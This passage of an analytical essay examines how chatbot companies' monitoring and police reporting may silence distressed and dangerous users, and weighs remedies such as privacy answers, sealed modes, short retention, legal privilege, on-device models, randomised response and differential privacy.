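These cases also make dangerous users look easier to recognise than they are, because investigators and journalists read the chats only after a killing. Nobody has counted the people who typed something similar and then did nothing, and the staff who reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025 had to judge it without knowing whether the user would act. Critics of Anthropic's San Francisco report call this kind of judgement "pre-crime", after the science fiction story in which police arrest people for murders they haven't yet committed.

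### Who goes quiet

The argument against reporting is that it frightens people who pose no danger. A new mother, for example, may have sudden, horrifying thoughts of hurting her baby and no wish to act on them. She needs to know that she should tell a doctor, and a chatbot could explain this within seconds. But if she has read that companies report users who write about violence, she may worry about losing her child and never ask.

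Teenagers may hide suicidal thoughts, as adolescents in the Maryland study did once they knew their parents would find out. A teenager whose account is linked to a parent's knows that the parent would get OpenAI's alert.

The effect on a frightened user depends on who else they can tell. Someone who tells a friend or a doctor instead may be better off, particularly since chatbots have sometimes made delusions worse. But one person in the Elon survey had told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts because a therapist might insist on hospital treatment. If that person came to fear the chatbot too, they might have nobody left to tell.

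Reporting may also miss the people it is meant to catch, because someone determined to hurt others can move to an AI system that nobody monitors. The company then loses the chance to notice the threat and warn the police.

The inequality b > p × L doesn't settle whether would-be attackers or people in distress are more likely to go quiet. A would-be attacker has more to lose from a report and is more likely to set off an alarm, so one who weighs the risks should stop typing first. But the messages in Florida came at five in the morning and shortly after one the next night, which doesn't suggest much calculation. People in distress run a smaller risk but may greatly overestimate it, and many have less to gain from typing than someone who needs help with a plan.

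### An example with numbers

Suppose 100 users of a chatbot are dangerous and 10,000 are distressed but harmless. The company's software flags 80% of the dangerous users and 1% of the distressed ones. These numbers are invented, as are the shares of people who fall silent in the table.

| Who falls silent | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80 | 100 | 44% |
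| Half of the dangerous users and a fifth of the distressed | 40 | 80 | 33% |
| Half of the distressed users only | 80 | 50 | 62% |

More than half of the alarms are false even before fear of being reported makes any users hold back. The software is 80 times as likely to flag a dangerous user as one who is only distressed, but there are 100 times as many distressed users.

Suppose 100 dangerous users and 10,000 distressed but harmless users talk to an AI system, and its monitoring software flags 80% of the first group and 1% of the second. The company detects 80 dangerous people and has 100 false alarms to review. If fear of being reported silences half of the dangerous users and a fifth of the distressed ones, the company detects only 40 dangerous people and still has 80 false alarms, so each alarm is less reliable. If fear instead silences half of the distressed users and none of the dangerous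 ones, the company still detects 80 dangerous people and has half as many false alarms to review.

In general, with d as the share of dangerous users who fall silent and s as the share of distressed users who do,

true alarms = 80 × (1 − d)

false alarms = 100 × (1 − s)

The alarms become less reliable if d is larger than s and more reliable if s is larger than d. The number of dangerous people the company detects depends only on d. Silencing another 1,000 distressed users removes ten false alarms, while silencing another ten dangerous users removes eight true ones. The most important unknown for the monitoring itself is therefore how many dangerous users stop typing.

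Nobody has measured d. The closest evidence comes from Berlin's clinic in Maryland, where patients stopped disclosing child abuse once therapists had to report it. That suggests d could be close to 1 among people who know about the reporting and have a crime to hide. But those patients were talking to a therapist who could explain the law, and d could be close to 0 among users who think of the chatbot as a diary.

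In the last row of the table, 5,000 people in distress have stopped talking to the chatbot because they fear being reported, though only 50 of them would ever have set off an alarm. A company that judged its monitoring by the alarms would see this as a success.

### Whether reporting is worth it

A fall from 80 true alarms to 40 doesn't mean the company should stop reporting. It could report all 80 only if dangerous users didn't know about the reporting, and arrests make it impossible to keep secret. The realistic alternative is to report nobody, and then police would hear about none of the 80.

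Suppose police can stop half of the dangerous users they hear about. With 40 true alarms, they stop 20. Of the 50 dangerous users who fell silent, some may give up their plans for lack of help, which would add to the benefit, and others may carry on unseen. As long as silence doesn't make these 50 users more dangerous, reporting still prevents more attacks than doing nothing.

The downside falls on the distressed users, 2,000 of whom have gone quiet in the same row of the table. If one in 100 of those came to serious harm because they didn't have the conversation, that would be 20 people, as many as the would-be attackers whom police stopped. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because an attacker can kill several people. But if the share of distressed users who go quiet rose by one percentage point, that would affect another 100 people, as many as all the dangerous users together.

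Human reviewers reduce a different problem, false reports. Suppose nobody has fallen silent, and reviewers dismiss nine in ten false alarms but also mistakenly dismiss one in ten true ones. Police would hear about 72 dangerous users and 10 distressed ones. The decision on the Tumbler Ridge account was the kind of mistake that would keep police from hearing about the other eight dangerous users. Looser criteria for reporting would prevent some of these mistakes, but police would visit more people like the man in San Francisco who said he was joking. If reviewers dismissed no true alarms and only half of the false ones, police would hear about 80 dangerous users and 50 distressed ones, and stories about the 50 would frighten others.

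Real proportions are probably more lopsided than in the example. If 1% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning set off a violence alarm, reviewers would get 12,000 false alarms a week from this group alone. OpenAI's software presumably does much better, but OpenAI hasn't published the error rate.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and another every six months, but it hasn't committed to publishing particular figures. Even complete counts of alarms, bans and referrals would leave out people who had stopped writing to the system because they feared being reported.

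## Ways to limit the fear and what they cost

A user who fears surveillance can ask the chatbot whether anyone will read the conversation. This is the easiest remedy, but it helps only if the chatbot answers accurately.

### When a user asks whether a chat is private

A chatbot may have learned its company's privacy policy in training, or be able to look it up. It usually has no way to check whether software has flagged the conversation, whether the user's employer runs the account, or whether a court has ordered the company to keep deleted chats. Its answers also vary, so two people who ask the same question about privacy may get different ones. Aaronson and Moreno (2026), in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, point out that each interaction with a chatbot is unique, and count this among the reasons companies struggle to put responsible AI into practice.

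Companies do have written rules for such answers. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, Claude should almost never lie to or actively deceive anyone, and should express no more confidence than the evidence supports. A business that builds a product on Claude can't instruct it to deceive users in ways that harm them, so a therapy app shouldn't be able to make Claude promise secrecy that doesn't exist. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets rules for how its models behave, also forbids misleading users. A model may keep a developer's instructions confidential but may not lie about them.

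Honesty from an AI system doesn't help much when the company hasn't published the facts. *AI Accomplices?*, a paper by Aaronson and Moreno for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, examines what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta say on their websites about violent content. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, a commentary by Markus Brinsa, discusses that paper alongside Anthropic's two best-known reports to the police. Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies cover what the company may do but leave out who decides, how fast, by what threshold, and what happens to flagged chats that staff don't report. Claude can't explain those details to users if Anthropic doesn't disclose them.

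A chatbot can go wrong by reassuring people falsely or by frightening them needlessly. Take the invented values from the custody example. Asking in full is worth 5 to the woman and would cost her 10,000 if the lawyer read it, while leaving out the wine is worth 3 and would cost her 500. She does better to mention the wine as long as

5 − 10,000p > 3 − 500p

which means that p, the chance of exposure, has to be below one in 4,750. If the chatbot's answer moves her estimate to the wrong side of that line, she makes the wrong choice.

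| True chance of exposure | What the chatbot tells her | What she does | Value to her | Value of her best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a hundred | The chat is completely private | Asks in full | −95 | 0 (don't ask) |
| One in a million | Anyone at the company might read it | Leaves out the wine | 3.00 | 4.99 (ask in full) |

On these numbers, wrongly reassuring one user does as much harm as wrongly frightening 48. But there may be far more than 48 low-risk users for every high-risk one. The harm from a needless warning is also easy to underestimate, because here it includes the chance that the frightened user mixes the tablet with a bottle of wine.

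The chatbot can describe when other people might see a chat and let the user work out which conditions apply to her. It could tell her that software scans every chat, that staff may read one that the software flags, that police rarely see any, and that the other side in a lawsuit can demand her chat history from her. It could also say that its advice depends on how much she drinks, not on her name or town. This takes four or five sentences and is better than either promising privacy or alarming her.

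### Promises that make people suspicious

Survey researchers have tested for decades whether a promise of confidentiality makes people more honest. *Confidentiality Assurances and Response* (Singer, Von Thurn and Miller, 1995) pooled these experiments and found that assurances slightly improved people's responses to sensitive questions. They made no real difference for innocuous ones.

Too much reassurance can make people more wary. In *Confidentiality Assurances in Surveys* (1992), Singer, Hippler and Schwarz found that people who received an elaborate assurance expected more threatening questions and were less willing to take part. They seem to have reasoned that a harmless survey wouldn't need to promise so much secrecy. In *Strangers on a Plane* (2011), John, Acquisti and Loewenstein found that people admitted to more misbehaviour on an unprofessional-looking website than on a professional-looking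 one, although the latter was presumably safer. The professional design made them worry about privacy.

A long privacy notice at the top of every chat could make users warier of asking questions they would otherwise have asked freely. The high school students who heard a doctor promise confidentiality reacted better, but they were imagining a visit about sex, drugs or mental health, where they would already have worried about privacy. It would make sense for a chatbot to explain its limits briefly when a user asks about them or mentions something like a custody hearing, and otherwise not to bring them up. I know of no trial of this timing with a real chatbot, though the experiments with privacy panels show that people respond to a prompt while they are typing.

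### Published thresholds and counts

A company that publishes its rules for reporting people lets users check whether they have reason to worry. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* proposes such rules for violent planning. Companies would refer users to the authorities only for credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence, and only after a person had reviewed the case. For content that is worrying but not clearly illegal, the company would decide how to respond, and 988, the American crisis line, could be a source of support.

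A new mother with horrifying thoughts about her baby could read that rule and see that it doesn't describe her, because she has no plan and no date. But a dangerous user can read it too and leave out the date. Participants in the phone surveys on suicidal thoughts did much the same when they lowered their ratings to avoid a call. A narrow rule will also miss people who never give specifics, and OpenAI's former standard of "credible and imminent planning" kept it from reporting the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

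*Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a Canadian proposal, would go beyond voluntary publication by requiring companies to disclose their safety protocols, assess risks and publish plans for reducing them, with an independent body enforcing the rules. It cites privacy and Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms as reasons to be wary of prioritizing reports to the police.

Publishing counts should calm people who overestimate the danger. OpenAI made about 200 referrals in a quarter, or about one for every four million of its roughly 800 million weekly users. But this average doesn't help the new mother much, because she would want to know how many people who write what she wants to write end up talking to the police. To answer her, a company would have to publish how many conversations its software flags on each subject, how many of those its staff read, and how many they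 report. OpenAI hasn't committed to that much detail in the reports it plans to publish.

Publishing counts of the people a company reports could also frighten users who had never thought about being reported. A user who believed that the company reported nobody would learn that it reports about 15 people a week. Honest figures could therefore make users more cautious on average, though this doesn't justify secrecy, because their fear would be well founded.

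### Notices and a sealed mode

In Part 1 of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis compares what five chatbots invite users to expect with what the companies allow themselves to do. The study covers policies, help pages and on-screen notices collected between 1 and 23 February 2026. Christakis treats unclear wording as a finding, and did not audit the companies' internal practices.

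Only Gemini warns users on screen that people may read their chats. Chats that a person has reviewed can stay on file for up to three years after the user deletes them. All five companies promise in some form not to sell chats. Christakis considers those promises genuine but thinks the companies disclose too little about the vendors that process conversations for them.

Christakis makes ten recommendations, several of which need only a change to the settings. Christakis says companies should let users refuse training without losing their chat history, and clicking thumbs-up should never cancel that refusal. The screen should state that people may review chats and how long the company keeps the reviewed ones. If a company can't run ads in a chatbot without damaging privacy and trust, it shouldn't run them. Christakis writes that uncertainty makes users censor themselves or tell too much under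 false assumptions. This is plausible, but the study doesn't measure either, and Christakis says the recommendations still need testing.

The most interesting of the ten recommendations is that companies should, where feasible, tell users when a conversation goes to a reviewer. If users trusted the notices, nearly all of them could conclude from hearing nothing that nobody had read their chats, an assurance that no general promise can give. However, a notice would also warn someone who is planning an attack. A company could delay it until the case is closed, but then users who had heard nothing could be sure only about older chats.

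Christakis's main proposal is a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health. It would have no training on users' chats, no advertising, short retention and as little human review as possible, and it would not use what people say there to personalise other chats. Encryption would enforce some of these limits, so users wouldn't have to trust the company to keep them. Christakis argues that labels warning people not to confide in a chatbot aren't enough, because they shift responsibility onto users while the chatbot keeps inviting them to confide.

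Sealed chats pose a problem when the software inside them detects a threat. If it can alert staff, the chat isn't fully sealed, and a user afraid of being reported has little reason to speak more freely. If it can't, the company gives up the chance to warn anyone. Christakis wants to preserve safety monitoring but doesn't prescribe an architecture, which leaves this choice open. Using a separate mode for sensitive subjects also signals that a person has something sensitive to discuss. The lawyer for the woman's former husband might not be able to read her sealed chats, but could ask her why she needed them. Sealing every chat by default would remove that clue.

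Sealing every sensitive chat would also take them all out of the training data, and no reweighting could bring them back.

### Short retention and temporary chats

A company can't hand over chats it has deleted. If it keeps chats for 30 days, someone who obtains its records gets one month of a person's conversations, instead of up to five years' worth under a longer policy. Temporary chats offer the shorter period for single conversations and usually keep them out of the user's history.

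There is some evidence that people open up when they expect a record to disappear. In *Temporary Sharing Prompts Unrestrained Disclosures That Leave Lasting Negative Impressions* (2017), Hofstetter, Rüppell and John found that people shared less inhibited photographs of themselves when they thought viewers would see them only briefly, but the viewers still formed a lasting bad impression. The participants expected other people to see their photographs, so the result may not apply to someone who fears a company or a court.

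The protection is also less certain than a 30-day limit suggests. A court can suspend deletion, as happened in the copyright case against OpenAI, and flagged chats are kept longer. A party to a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence, so the woman could get into trouble if she switched to automatic deletion during the custody case. To avoid that, she would have to switch before anyone was considering going to court.

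Deletion also has practical drawbacks. A user who comes back with the same illness has to explain it again because the chatbot has no history of it. Police may also need old messages. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account eight months before the shooting, so a strict 30-day limit with no exception for flagged chats would have deleted the messages long before anyone asked for them.

### A legal privilege for AI conversations

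Sam Altman suggested in 2025 that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor, and called for something like an "AI privilege". A legislature or a court could create such a privilege, which would prevent either side in a lawsuit from demanding what a user had told a chatbot. Court rulings so far give users little protection of this kind.

The best precedent is *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). A police officer, Mary Lu Redmond, had shot a man dead, and his family wanted the notes from her later counselling sessions. The US Supreme Court ruled against them and recognised a privilege for psychotherapy in the federal courts. It argued that the courts would lose little evidence, because without the privilege patients would never say the incriminating things to their therapists.

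That argument is weaker for chatbots. Most people in the Elon survey called themselves open and honest with AI, although no privilege protected their conversations. A privilege would therefore keep courts from using confessions that people already make without it. In the custody case, the judge would have to decide where the children will be safe without a truthful account of how much their mother drinks.

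A privilege for AI chats might not make people much more candid. Justice Scalia, who dissented in *Jaffee*, doubted that many patients hold back for fear of a future lawsuit. Shuman and Weiner's *The Privilege Study* (1982) lends him some support. It found that the psychotherapy privilege had little influence on whether people sought help, partly because few patients knew about it. Similarly, most people in DuckDuckGo's survey didn't know that courts can demand AI chats, and a new privilege can't reassure them about a danger they haven't heard of. It would matter most to people already in a dispute, but their lawyers tell them not to confide in chatbots.

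Lawmakers would also have to decide who holds the privilege. A company that could invoke it might hide its chatbot's replies from the families of people who were harmed. If only users could invoke it, those who wanted to sue could produce their chats. In either case, company staff could still review chats unless the law restricted that too. The privilege would also need exceptions for serious threats, and each exception would give frightened users something new to worry about.

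### Models on the user's own device

Someone who downloads a model and runs it on a laptop sends nothing to a company. There are no reviewers, no classifiers reporting to staff, and no account for the police to ask about. This remedy lowers p the most for people who fear the company or the state. I found no experiment testing whether they then speak more freely.

Running a model on her own laptop protects the woman less, because her former husband's lawyer can demand those chats as easily as chats on a server, and a relative who knows her password can read them. She would also get weaker advice. Models that fit on a laptop are smaller than those the companies run, and the small open models in Singh and colleagues' test did worse when a case was worded the way a patient would talk.

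If nobody monitors a model, conversations with it can't lead to a warning about an attack. But people determined to avoid monitoring can already use such a model, so the added risk depends on how many dangerous people would switch to one only if switching became easy.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, is a compromise between processing requests on the phone and sending them to ordinary servers. Requests that are too hard for the phone go to Apple servers designed to process them without storing them or letting staff see them. Apple publishes the server software so that outside experts can inspect it, but ordinary users still have to trust those experts.

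### Learning about the group without exposing anyone

Companies and researchers often want to know how many people do something without needing to know who they are. In *Randomized Response* (1965), the economist Stanley Warner showed that they can estimate the number even if no individual's answer is reliable. Warner's respondents used a spinner, but the method is easier to follow with coins.

Suppose a company wants to know how many of 1,000 users drink heavily. Each user tosses a coin in private. Anyone who gets heads answers truthfully. Anyone who gets tails tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. If 300 of the users drink heavily, these are the expected answers:

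| First toss | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Heads (500 people answer truthfully) | 150 | 350 |
| Tails (500 people let the second toss decide) | 250 | 250 |
| All | 400 | 600 |

The company sees only the last row. It knows that the coins alone produce a "yes" from a quarter of all users, and that only half of the users answered truthfully, so

share who drink heavily = 2 × share who answered yes − 0.5

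which gives 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3, the correct 30%. Yet nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the wine or the coin. Of the 400 people who said yes, 225 drink heavily and 175 don't.

The protection is only partial. Before the woman answered, the company would have put the chance that she was a heavy drinker at 30%. After a "yes" it would put the chance at 56%, which would be weak evidence in a legal case. The method also makes the company's estimate of the share of heavy drinkers less precise. With 1,000 users, the standard error rises from 1.4 to 3.1 percentage points, and the company would need about 4.6 times as many people to get the original precision back. A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily survey that many.

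Randomised response makes people somewhat more honest. In *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research*, Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues (2005) found six studies that could check each person's answer against the truth. On average, 38% of answers were wrong with randomised response and 49% with other methods. John and colleagues (2018) found in *When and Why Randomized Response Techniques (Fail to) Elicit the Truth* that the method sometimes backfires because innocent people don't want to say "yes" just because of a coin toss. If half of the 175 light drinkers whose coin toss required a "yes" refused to say it, the estimate would drop from 30% to about 12%. Software could toss the coins and send the answer automatically, but then users would have to trust the software.

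Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced in 2006, turns the same idea into a general guarantee. A method satisfies it if changing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. In the coin example, a heavy drinker says "yes" 75% of the time and anyone else 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so ε is about 1.1. The guarantee weakens when the same question is repeated. If the company asked the woman every day for a month and she tossed new coins each time, she would say "yes" on about 22 days, and a light drinker would on about eight.

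A company that already holds the data can add random noise to the total instead of to each answer. If it counts each user once and chooses ε = 0.1, the published count will typically be off by about 14. That hardly matters for a count of 5,000 people who asked about alcohol and sleeping tablets, but it makes a count of 12 useless. The noise protects users from people who read the statistics, but the raw chats stay on the company's servers and can still be subpoenaed.

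Conversations are harder to summarise than yes-or-no answers. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, a system Anthropic designed to summarise them without exposing private details. Claude records the topic and a few other features of each conversation, and software groups similar conversations. Claude then writes a title and summary for each group, under instructions to leave out private details. Clio drops groups with too few users, and Claude checks the remaining summaries for private details before any analyst sees them. In a test on 19,476 invented chats with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

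Clio protects people from curious analysts. It can't give a mathematical guarantee, because it depends on a model to identify private information, and its rule about small groups hides the rare cases that researchers studying fear would most like to see. Anthropic has also used it to find networks of spam accounts, so the company can trace a pattern back to the accounts behind it when it wants to enforce its rules. In *Urania* (2025), Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google built a similar system with differential privacy, which gives a mathematical guarantee but loses some detail.

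Whether any of this reassures users depends on how companies explain it. In *"I need a better description"*, Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021) surveyed 2,424 people. People were more willing to share information when they thought a leak was less likely, but the usual descriptions of differential privacy gave them haphazard ideas of which leaks it prevents. Someone who reads that her data is "differentially private" may wrongly think that no employee can open her chats.

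Aggregate analysis also can't replace reading when the purpose is to stop a particular person. A count can show that threats of shootings doubled in a month, but someone has to open a conversation to find out who made one. Nor can a chatbot advise the woman based on a coin toss. She has to tell it about the wine, so her own chat needs a protection other than aggregate analysis.
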